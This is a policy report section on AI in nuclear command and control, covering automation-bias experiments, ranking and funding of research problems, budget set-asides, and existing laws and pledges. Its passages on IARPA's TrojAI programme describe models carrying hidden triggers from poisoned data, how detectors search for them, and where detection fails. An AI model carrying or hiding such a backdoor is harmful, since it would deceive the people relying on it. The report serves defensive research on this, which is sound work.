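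Recent U.S. trials of battle-management software show that machines can produce far more output than people can check. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer spending ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check one company's output. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, although the Air Force says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

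### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can cause a missile warning crew to accept a false alarm, or to overlook a real attack because the software gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. The system Petrov distrusted in 1983 was wrong, so his doubts were not an example of algorithm aversion.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the system that should have recognised friendly aircraft. The software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. Horowitz and Kahn also cite an established practice of defaulting to the automatic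 settings.

The Patriot crews were poorly placed to judge independently. They saw symbols on a screen instead of aircraft, and a missile heading for their own radar would have left them little time to consult anyone. Where automatic settings are the norm, an operator who wants to hold fire presumably has to justify it. A missile-warning crew has some advantages over the Patriot crews, because it has minutes instead of seconds and only reports its confidence to others, who then confer.

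In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result out of unwarranted distrust. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* instead lists the accident among cases where people misconstrued information from automated systems. If the crew did misconstrue the information, a clearer display might have helped them more than training in when to trust the system.

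### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this problem in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

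People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But many participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

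The experiment also can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both tighter conditions and better-hidden features, and they always came last.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The denominators seem to include trials in which the advice was right. In the paper's statistical model, the chance of following the advice when it was wrong was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

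Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the comparison group in 45.1%, which would make distrust far more common than automation bias. Both figures are probably much too high. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 trials with advice, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore appear to have included nearly all of these trials, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and so to have mistaken keeping a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed for distrust.

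The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the paper acknowledges that the experiment can't establish this. The cadets also knew more about AI than the comparison group, got more of the practice rounds right (77% against 52%), and took the survey three years later.

Other experiments found more harm from bad advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulated threat-identification tasks in which a robot's random feedback reduced participants' accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had identified civilian allies than when they had identified enemies. If warning crews behaved similarly, bad advice from an AI might be more likely to make them dismiss a real warning than accept a false one, but nobody has tested this on them.

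Fatigue can distort confidence even when it doesn't reduce detection. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a 2025 study in which people looked for undersea threats, sometimes with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when participants were alert. When they were tired, their detection rate with the software did not fall, but they became more confident in their false alarms. This matters for crews who work through the night and mainly report how confident they are.

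Most of the evidence on senior officers is about their opinions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in AI systems used in a fictional war. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. An officer who reports more trust in shared control when under no time pressure could still follow a wrong alert with three minutes to decide.

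There is even less evidence about political leaders. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that leaders may mistake the fluent statistical output of language models for reasoned judgment and be tempted to hand over responsibility for going to war. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

| Study | Resemblance to nuclear warning crews | Resemblance to national leaders |
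|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Low: untrained adults working alone, with nothing at stake | Very low: a picture-matching task with two answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | Moderate: military training, but no experience of warning duty and no team | Low: students at the start of their careers |
| Lushenko | Low: officers rated descriptions and did not use a system | Moderate: some may later advise leaders |

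Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so probably no one has published a comparable experiment on nuclear crews.

### What could help in a decision lasting minutes

Displaying the machine's uncertainty takes only seconds of a crew's time. The closest evidence of its effect comes from the labels in the aircraft experiments. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The advice was equally likely to be right with either label, so the label gave the cadets no useful information. In the larger survey, the label mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average. A confidence display can evidently influence people, so a badly calibrated one is dangerous. Kahn and colleagues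 cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding.

Another proposal is to make people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments used this procedure, but neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order helps. Some participants still abandoned correct answers after seeing the advice. The procedure could take a minute of a three-minute assessment, and a crew that has recorded a wrong answer may be reluctant to change it. One officer could instead judge the raw sensor data while a colleague reads the AI's score. This would take little extra time, but it would require a second qualified person and a rule for handling disagreements.

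Training with seeded errors, in which instructors plant mistakes in the AI's output, takes no time during a real alarm and addresses a problem that grows as AI improves. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the best machine-made plans in an Air Force trial were 97% viable, so a planning tool like that one might make its users less watchful. The review suggests that encountering errors keeps people alert, but it does not show that the effect of a training course lasts.

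If evaluators also use planted errors to score a crew, the crew would have to catch about 60 in a row to show, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than 5% of them. Instructors would need to mix in correct alarms so that crews did not learn to reject everything.

Independent channels have the best operational record. In 1979 and 1980, officers resolved false alarms by calling the people who ran the sensors. A call might take a minute, and it helps only if the person who answers has not relied on the same AI output. Crews also need to practise using the channel. The cadets followed the AI's wrong advice about 8% of the time even though they could see the evidence that contradicted it.

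An enforced delay, in which the system accepts no confirmation for a set period, has the weakest support because none of these experiments tested one. It should help if new evidence arrives during the wait, as when a missile rises into radar view. A one-minute delay would take up a third of a three-minute assessment and, if nobody saved time elsewhere, a sixth of the president's estimated six minutes. A delay makes more sense for AI-drafted plans during a crisis that lasts days, when waiting overnight often does little harm.

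### Testing whether the team does better

Lushenko cites a 2024 study by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, although people often assume that each will correct the other's mistakes. An experiment for missile warning should therefore compare the crew alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same set of events.

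Suppose the crew alone is right about 80% of events, the AI alone about 90%, and the team about 88%. The team does better than the crew alone but worse than the AI alone. If the crew's and the AI's errors are independent, both are wrong about 2% of events, so a team that always knew which to believe would be right 98% of the time. A team that scored 92% would have gained two of the eight percentage points available over the AI alone. As in tests of the software alone, researchers should count false alarms and missed attacks separately.

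The participants should be serving or recently retired warning officers, working in their normal crews. Each crew would assess some events with the AI and others without it, and never see the same event twice. Researchers would randomly assign three or ten minutes to each event to isolate the effect of time pressure. Some sessions should be held at the end of a night shift. In others, a senior officer would endorse a wrong AI assessment before the crew reported, to test whether crew members felt able to disagree. Most events should be harmless, as they are in real service.

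Researchers would need about 1,350 judgments in each condition to distinguish a team that is right 93% of the time from an AI that is right 90% of the time, assuming the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each crew judged 30 events, this would take 45 crews, and more in practice because one crew's judgments tend to be similar. The trial might have to run for years or include trainees. A smaller version with former senior officials could show how an AI assessment affects a threat conference, but it would involve too few people to estimate error rates.

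The same experiment could quantify human control. The 2025 workshop's participants knew of no American metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command systems. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states have not yet defined which actions must remain under human oversight.

One useful measure is how often people look at the evidence behind the AI's answer. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a suitable task. Participants searched satellite data for troop movements with a simulated AI that was right 67% or 84% of the time, and they could accept its classification or open three pieces of the underlying data. In a warning trial, researchers could record whether crews opened the data and how much time they had left afterwards.

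A more direct measure would be to give matched crews identical sensor data but opposite AI assessments. If 70% of crews report an attack when the AI reports one, and 20% do so when it doesn't, the difference in the AI's assessment has shifted the rate of attack reports by 50 percentage points. Researchers would then keep the AI's assessment fixed and change the sensor data. If the reports hardly change, the crews are approving the AI's assessment without judging the evidence, even though a human has confirmed every report.

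## Choosing the research problems and organising public money for them

Warning models, language models and the crews who rely on them raise more research problems than any government will pay to study. Danger alone is a poor guide to which problems should come first. Invented facts in a language model's summary could mislead a nuclear planner, but they are also a problem for commercial customers, so AI companies will work on them with or without a defence ministry's help. Other problems are dangerous and neglected, but so poorly understood that another $10 million would probably produce no measurable progress.

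### A way to rank the problems

A funder can score each problem from 1 to 3 on three criteria and multiply the scores:

priority = consequence × tractability × need for public money

A problem scores 3 for consequence if a failure could create or hide a warning of attack, or disable several safeguards at once. It scores 2 if the failure would mislead people who still have other evidence, and 1 if it would only waste time or money. For tractability, a problem scores 3 if about $10 million over two years would very probably produce measurable progress, and 1 if nobody knows how to make such progress. For the need for public money, it scores 3 if no commercial customer wants the problem solved, and 1 if industry will solve it without public funding.

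Multiplying works better than adding because a low score on one criterion should pull the whole result down. A dangerous and tractable problem that industry is already solving would get 7 out of 9 by addition but only 9 out of 27 by multiplication.

Two other criteria are not part of the product. The need for classified data determines who can do the work, but not whether it is worth doing. When two problems score equally, the one more useful to both sides of a possible agreement ranks higher. Rival states could share methods for avoiding false alarms, because both gain if each avoids them, but each would hide its methods for spotting the other's decoys.

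The scores in this table are the author's own judgments.

| Problem | Consequence | Tractability | Public need | Priority | Classified data needed | Useful to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: a common set of reconstructed false alarms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | Little at first | High |
| Warning models: errors shared by satellite and radar software | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Most | High |
| Operators: whether crews judge better with AI than without it | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Some | High |
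| Warning models: the gap between simulated and real launches | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | Most | Medium |
| Warning models: decoys and false heat sources | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 | Most | Low |
| Language models: what summaries and lists of options leave out | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Some | High |
| Language models: advice that changes with the wording | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | Little | Medium |
| Verification: showing a rival that a limit is being kept | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Some | High |
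| All models: hidden triggers from poisoned training data | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Little | High |
| Language models: invented facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Little | Medium |

The set of reconstructed false alarms comes first because it is cheap and researchers could reuse it in later tests of warning models. Public accounts of the 1979, 1980 and 1983 alarms are detailed enough to begin the work, although engineers would have to simulate the Soviet satellite readings. Russian or Chinese engineers could run the same set on their own systems without sharing the results.

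The scores are coarse, so a single disagreement can change a problem's priority substantially. Scoring verification 2 for tractability, for example, would double its priority from 9 to 18. For problems like this, a small grant to test whether progress is possible may be worth more than the score suggests. A funder should also have several people score the list separately before comparing answers, then start by investigating the problems on which they disagree most.

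### Two existing lists of priorities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, used a similar method for AI safety in general. With the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of research areas from a list of 105, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" was the product of its two average ratings, at most 25.

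The highest-ranked research area, at 21.25, was predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks came second, but they have little to do with command and control because they mainly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The exact ranking deserves little weight. The researchers invited 515 people, about one in ten answered, and each respondent rated about five areas on average. Only three people rated the top-ranked area's importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.8 and it would have ranked third. Two areas in the top 15 averaged 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability, although the researchers say the list includes only areas that averaged at least 4 on both measures.

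The ratings are more informative for areas that many people rated. About 15 experts rated research on evaluation methods at 4.14 for importance and 4.20 for tractability, with unusually little disagreement. That supports putting a common test set near the top of a nuclear list. Four experts rated the detection of modified models or poisoned data at 4.00 for importance and 3.00 for tractability. That tractability score is more hopeful than the one in the table above, which is the lowest possible because so much of the problem remained unsolved after years of work in TrojAI, an American intelligence programme.

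O'Brien and colleagues also list areas that experts consider important but too hard for a two-year, $10 million project. Access control scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and supply chain security for models and data scored 4.57 and 3.00. Both areas matter greatly for nuclear uses because they help keep language models isolated and training data free of tampering. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger coordinated programmes of two to five years for such areas.

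The second list is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a draft of which more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. It sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment, without ranking the topics. The participants included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and American universities and AI companies, all speaking for themselves.

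Song and colleagues' most useful idea for nuclear policy is the "area of mutual interest", a topic on which competitors gain by sharing what they learn. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. For AI, Song and colleagues suggest that risk thresholds, risk-management standards and some evaluations could be such areas. The comparison is weaker for nuclear forces, because an enemy that learns of a flaw in a missile-warning system can use it to deceive the system. Rivals could therefore share test methods much more readily than test results.

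Neither list was designed for nuclear uses. The Singapore document mainly covers general-purpose AI, so a narrow classifier for rocket plumes is largely outside its scope, and the survey focused on large language models. Only one of the 43 survey respondents who described themselves worked mainly for a government. Neither project scored topics by whether industry would do the work anyway or whether the work requires secret data, though a nuclear programme's spending should depend largely on these two considerations.

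### Who could fund the research

**Defence and intelligence research agencies.** The best-documented example is TrojAI, a programme to detect hidden triggers in trained models. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for American intelligence agencies, announced it in February 2019, started work in 2020, extended it in 2022 and has now ended it. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, lists four lead contractors that built detectors and four other organisations that tested them, but gives no budget.

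*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes mixed results. The testers created 19,264 models, about half of them with a hidden trigger. Some detectors looked for odd statistics in a model's internal numbers, which was fast but worked poorly on large models. Others worked backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger, which was probably the most successful approach but needed far more computing. Methods built for images often failed on text, and no team could be sure it had removed a trigger completely. The report calls large language models an unsolved security problem.

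TrojAI took almost seven years from announcement to final report, and its subject changed greatly in that time. Language models were small when it began, and the teams could not start on large ones until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023. IARPA ran the programme in rounds, which let it start with image classifiers and add text models and later large language models. A nuclear programme would need the same flexibility, because researchers following a fixed five-year plan written in 2026 would probably be studying obsolete models by the end.

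The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run related programmes. The Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme, which began around 2020, developed defences against adversarial inputs and released free testing software. The earlier Assured Autonomy programme studied how to monitor machine-learning components in vehicles and aircraft. Both have ended, as DARPA programmes normally do after about four years. The agency is good at showing that something can be done, but a warning model needs testing after every retraining while it is in service.

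**Nuclear weapons laboratories.** The American laboratories have cleared staff, secure computers and steady funding. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that the laboratories, production plants and related work will cost $193 billion from 2025 to 2034. Its cost table does not list AI separately. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, uses AI to simulate warheads and leads some of the government's testing of commercial models for nuclear and radiological risks. Sandia, one of the laboratories, was among the testers in TrojAI.

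The laboratories do not buy missile-warning systems, which gives them some independence from the Space Force. But they depend on the nuclear budget, and outsiders would see little of their work. Their expertise is mainly in warheads, so they would need access to the military's early-warning data.

**Civil science grants.** In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by private donors. It took applications in two rounds, the last in early 2024. Academic reviewers choose the projects and the researchers publish their results, so the work is open and independent of any military buyer. But the researchers never see a real warning system, and a university group may lose its best people when a three-year grant runs out. The summary page of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Expert Survey* recommends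 that Congress or agencies such as the NSF fund the most promising areas directly, and that companies waive their charges for research groups that can't afford access to the best models.

**Government AI institutes.** Britain set up its AI institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Such institutes can examine commercial models before release, which few universities can do, so they are well suited to testing the advice that models give in a crisis. They are more exposed to politics than the NSF. For example, the American institute received a new name and mission in 2025, after a change of administration.

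ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research, has allotted £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. These guarantees need an exact description of the task, so they suit the simple checks around a warning model better than the model itself.

Rival nuclear states have no publicly known joint research programme on nuclear AI. The Singapore conference showed that American and Chinese scientists can agree on a list of topics, but a list costs far less than a laboratory and commits nobody to further work. A modest next step would be for both governments to pay their own researchers to work on the same unclassified test set and compare methods once a year, though this could stop whenever relations worsened.

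The ratings below are again the author's judgments.

| Source of money | Access to secret data | Independence from the buyer | Openness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence research agencies | Good | Moderate | Moderate; high in TrojAI | Low: programmes end |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Very good for warheads, less so for warning | Moderate | Low | High |
| Civil science grants | None | High | High | Low to moderate |
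| Government AI institutes and ARIA | Some | High | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Joint international research | None | High | High | Low |

Foreign ministries and philanthropies pay for much of the public policy work on AI in nuclear command. Longview Philanthropy, for example, supports the second phase of a project described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). The institute plans an executive committee and four working groups, covering competition, views from other countries, technical trends, and norms. Such projects can bring together people from rival states who would not meet in a government laboratory, but they can't run a model on classified infrared data. The institute's workshop in April 2025 also concluded that no existing framework credibly covers the certification of AI in military systems, let alone in NC3.

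### Open research followed by classified testing

None of these funders is both open and able to use secret data. A programme can get round this by starting with open research on unclassified problems that resemble the real ones, then having a separate body do the classified testing.

The first tier would use stand-ins for real warning data, intelligence files and crews. Developers of warning models could work with wildfire images, thermal images of drones and telescope recordings. Studies of language models can use invented crises, and early trials of warning crews can use trainees at simulated displays. Researchers from any country could take part, publish their results and criticise one another's work.

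The second tier could work like TrojAI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published some models for developing detectors and withheld others. Each team sent its detector to NIST in a sealed software container, and NIST ran it on the withheld models without an internet connection. NIST then posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

The testers considered giving the teams the hidden models but decided against it, because researchers could then have studied the models by hand, and the aim was a tool that works without its inventors. Because research software often breaks and its authors could not restart it inside the sealed system, NIST first let teams try their containers on a small practice server.

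For its official results, NIST also required software that could retrain itself on a new set of models. This feature would be even more valuable for missile warning. A testing body with security clearance could take a detector developed on wildfire images, retrain it on secret recordings of missile launches, and measure its performance on recordings not used in the retraining. The detector's developers would not need clearance or see any of the recordings.

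Some of TrojAI's rules would have to be stricter for a classified test. NIST returned technical logs to the teams, but in a classified test these logs could contain secret data. A team could also learn something about the hidden recordings by submitting 100 slightly different detectors and comparing their scores. TrojAI limited how often teams could submit, but a classified tester might allow just two attempts a year and report only whether a detector had passed.

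The design fails if success on the stand-ins does not carry over to the real problem, and one TrojAI experiment gives reason for concern. Four detectors scored perfectly on 12 language models in which every hidden trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On models whose triggers worked less reliably, the detectors' performance varied widely and was at worst no better than guessing. Twelve models is too small a sample to be strong evidence, but a funder who had seen only the perfect scores might have thought the problem was solved.

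The testing body should therefore report, at least to the funder, whether the detectors that did best in the open tier also did best in the classified one. If the two rankings are unrelated, the funder should stop paying for that stand-in and find a better one. This check would take little extra work, because the testers would already have both sets of scores.

Sandia and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory are plausible testers, since both took part in TrojAI and do classified work. But both earn much of their income from defence or nuclear contracts. To protect their judgment, a government could pay for the testing from a separate budget line and have the testers report to someone other than the official buying the warning system.

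TrojAI was meant to be open to outside researchers, but Reese and colleagues write that it engaged fewer of them than they had hoped. They add that the published models still proved useful to people around the world. A nuclear programme might have to pay outside teams to take part, particularly since some academics could be reluctant to work on a nuclear project.

### Roles inside the American government

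The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that five parts of the government jointly write a standard method for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear systems. A sixth, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), would then apply it with STRATCOM.

| Body | Proposed role | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon office for nuclear deterrence policy and programmes | Helps write the method | Oversees nuclear modernisation |
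| Pentagon policy office | Helps write the method | Keeps it in line with defence policy and international commitments |
| NNSA | Helps write it, then advises | Is responsible for the stockpile and skilled in simulation |
| DARPA | Helps write it, then advises | Has experience of attacking AI systems to find weaknesses |
| STRATCOM | Helps write it and apply it | Operates the forces and understands escalation risks |
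| CDAO | Leads on applying it, with STRATCOM | Already tests and oversees the Pentagon's AI |

Most of this division is sensible, because the people who write a standard should not be the only ones who judge whether a system meets it. The exception is STRATCOM, which would help write the method, help apply it and then use the approved systems. Its officers know better than anyone what happens in a warning centre, so they should be involved, but they would also be under pressure to get new equipment into service. A separate body could test the systems and provide the evidence, while STRATCOM described the conditions of use. The memo includes no budget for the work, so each office would have to take money from something else.

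The memo also recommends that DARPA and the CDAO join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which brings together senior officials from the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, including the NNSA. The council endorses military requirements, approves trade-offs and makes sure that new warheads fit the missiles and aircraft that will carry them. None of its current members specialises in AI. DARPA could tell the council about weaknesses found in early research, and the CDAO could report how systems perform in military use.

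The two offices could become full members or attend a subcommittee. A subcommittee would be easier, because the council can create one itself, while changing its membership would presumably need an act of Congress. A seat would be of limited use if decisions about warning software never reached the council, whose main concern is weapons. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would be stronger with a rule that no AI tool may enter NC3 until the council has seen its test results. It would also help to include someone whose career does not depend on the modernisation programme.

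### What half a percent would buy

A small fixed share of the nuclear command budget could pay for the research and testing. The Congressional Budget Office's latest projection, from April 2025, puts the cost of American command, control, communications and early warning at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. Early warning accounts for $78 billion of this, communications for $41 billion and command and control for $35 billion. Half a percent of the total is $770 million, or an average of $77 million a year.

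At the project size used in the expert survey, $10 million over two years, $77 million a year could support about 15 projects at once. The next table shows how long the set-aside would take to match other sums, at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. The $40 million is what Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, planned in 2025 to spend on 21 areas of AI safety research, according to O'Brien and colleagues. The table omits TrojAI because its page gives no budget.

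| Programme | Money | Time for the set-aside to match it |
|---|---|---|
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | 3 months |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals | $40 million | 6 months |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 1 year |
| Britain's AI institute, initial funding | £100 million | 20 months |

Half a percent is therefore a large sum for AI safety research but a small one for nuclear modernisation. The Congressional Budget Office adds about 16% to its total for all nuclear forces because such programmes have usually cost more than planned. If the command and warning systems overran by the same percentage, the extra cost would be about $24 billion, more than 30 times the set-aside.

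Congress could instead apply the percentage only to new equipment, which will presumably bring in most of the AI. Modernisation accounts for $79 billion of the $154 billion, so half a percent would yield about $40 million a year. This base is easier to defend, since operators of an old radio network gain little from research on learned models. But with either base, the research budget would grow whenever a satellite programme ran over budget, even if nobody had added any AI. The full base has already grown to $154 billion from the $58 billion that the Congressional Budget Office projected for the same group of systems for 2017 to 2026.

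The projection also predates the current budget, because it uses the request the government sent to Congress in March 2024. Defense spending has since risen, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026) indicates. If spending on command and warning systems also rose by 17% from its projected 2025 level of $14.1 billion, half a percent of it would be about $82 million a year, but the overall increase does not show how much these systems received.

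Missile defence further complicates the calculation, because part of the budget for President Trump's planned Golden Dome system would pay for early warning. The system would include satellites that detect and track missiles, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the White House budget office listed about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal year 2027. Only $398 million of this was in the regular appropriations request. The rest depended on a separate budget bill that the Senate can pass without the usual 60 votes.

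A set-aside written into the regular defence appropriation would therefore collect about $2 million from Golden Dome, while one covering both sources would collect $87 million. Most of the larger figure would come from interceptors, which do not belong in a budget for nuclear command. The law would have to name the warning and tracking satellites, whichever bill paid for them.

An annual budget of $77 million could provide $25 million for five open research projects at the survey's rate, $30 million for the classified testing body, $12 million for trials with warning crews and $10 million for work with other countries. If a cleared specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the testing body could employ 50 people and have $10 million left for computers. The split and the staff cost are illustrative, but they show that testing would probably cost more than any single research project.

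The money would be hard to spend well in the first year. O'Brien and colleagues describe a shortage of researchers with the right skills, and new staff at the testing body would need security clearances before they could start. A government could begin with about $20 million, enough for the false-alarm collection and a few open projects, and increase the budget as the testing body hires.

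## What existing laws and pledges on nuclear AI cover

A government may want to rule out some uses of AI in nuclear command and control even if research shows the tools are reliable. No treaty that a nuclear-armed state has joined rules out any such use. As of December 2026, the existing laws and pledges consisted of a handful of joint statements, one provision of American law, a UN General Assembly resolution and the contracts of AI companies. Most of these keep a person in charge of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but few apply to the warnings, plans and advice on which a leader would base that decision.

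### Joint statements from 2022 to 2024

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint pledge in 2022, in a paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Executing" covers sending and carrying out an order. "Informing" matters more because it plausibly covers an officer's assessment of a missile warning and perhaps a planner's briefing paper. But the three governments did not list the critical actions, so each can decide for itself whether a summary written by a language model counts.

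The pledge is a political statement, so a government can drop it without breaking any law. Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), attributes the pledge's wording only to France and Britain, and cites the United States for a narrower phrase it later agreed with China. This difference, which the Assembly did not explain, does not prove that the United States has abandoned the pledge.

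Similar wording appeared in a "blueprint for action" at a summit on military AI in September 2024. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. China did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

Two months later China accepted a shorter commitment. Nover reports in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting on 16 November 2024, agreed for the first time that people, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" but leaves out the actions that inform or execute that decision. Under this wording AI could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person made the choice. The leaders set up no way to verify compliance.

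### American law

Congress addressed AI in nuclear systems in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section's main sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, or the weakening of "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

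These three safeguards cover more than the decision to launch. If software that checked whether an emergency action message was genuine could be fooled, it would raise a question under the second safeguard. A machine that replaced the silo crew in a launch would conflict with the third. But the sentence does not cover how the president reaches a decision. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

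Section 1638 has little legal force. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as enacted and as applying mainly to the government in its entry for the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*. But the section is headed "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for opinions, and its policy sentence is worded only as what AI "should not" do. It bans no particular system and sets no penalty. Members of Congress can ask officials how they apply it, but a foreign government has no way to find out. Encode's claim that the measure "ensures" a stronger role for human judgment therefore overstates its effect.

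Later defence acts have dealt with military AI more broadly. LawAI reports that the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI and develop a standard method for assessing the models it uses. If officials applied that method to nuclear tools, it could do more for reliability than section 1638 does, because someone would have to examine the tools. Congressional committee drafts of the fiscal 2027 act include provisions on autonomous weapons and on buying AI.

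In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and a bipartisan group in the House proposed the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have banned federal spending on any autonomous weapons system that, without meaningful human control, launches a nuclear weapon or selects or engages targets for a nuclear launch. A spending ban is stronger than a policy statement because officials who violate it can face penalties.

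The clause on targets would have extended the bill beyond the launch decision. In Austin Long's example, AI notices that a missile has failed and assigns its target to another missile. The bill would have prohibited this unless a person controlled the reassignment. Missile-warning software and language models that draft options for a planner would have remained legal. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without passing it.

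### The General Assembly resolution

Resolution 80/23 covers more functions than any of the other texts. In it, the General Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. The preamble lists several technical problems that researchers study, including hallucinations, automation bias and shorter response times. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks these states to tell relevant international forums how they carry out those policies, but this reporting is voluntary and without prejudice to national security.

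The resolution is not binding, because the Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, even when it uses the word "demands". It also does not define "control" or "oversight", so a state could claim to comply by having one officer watch a screen.

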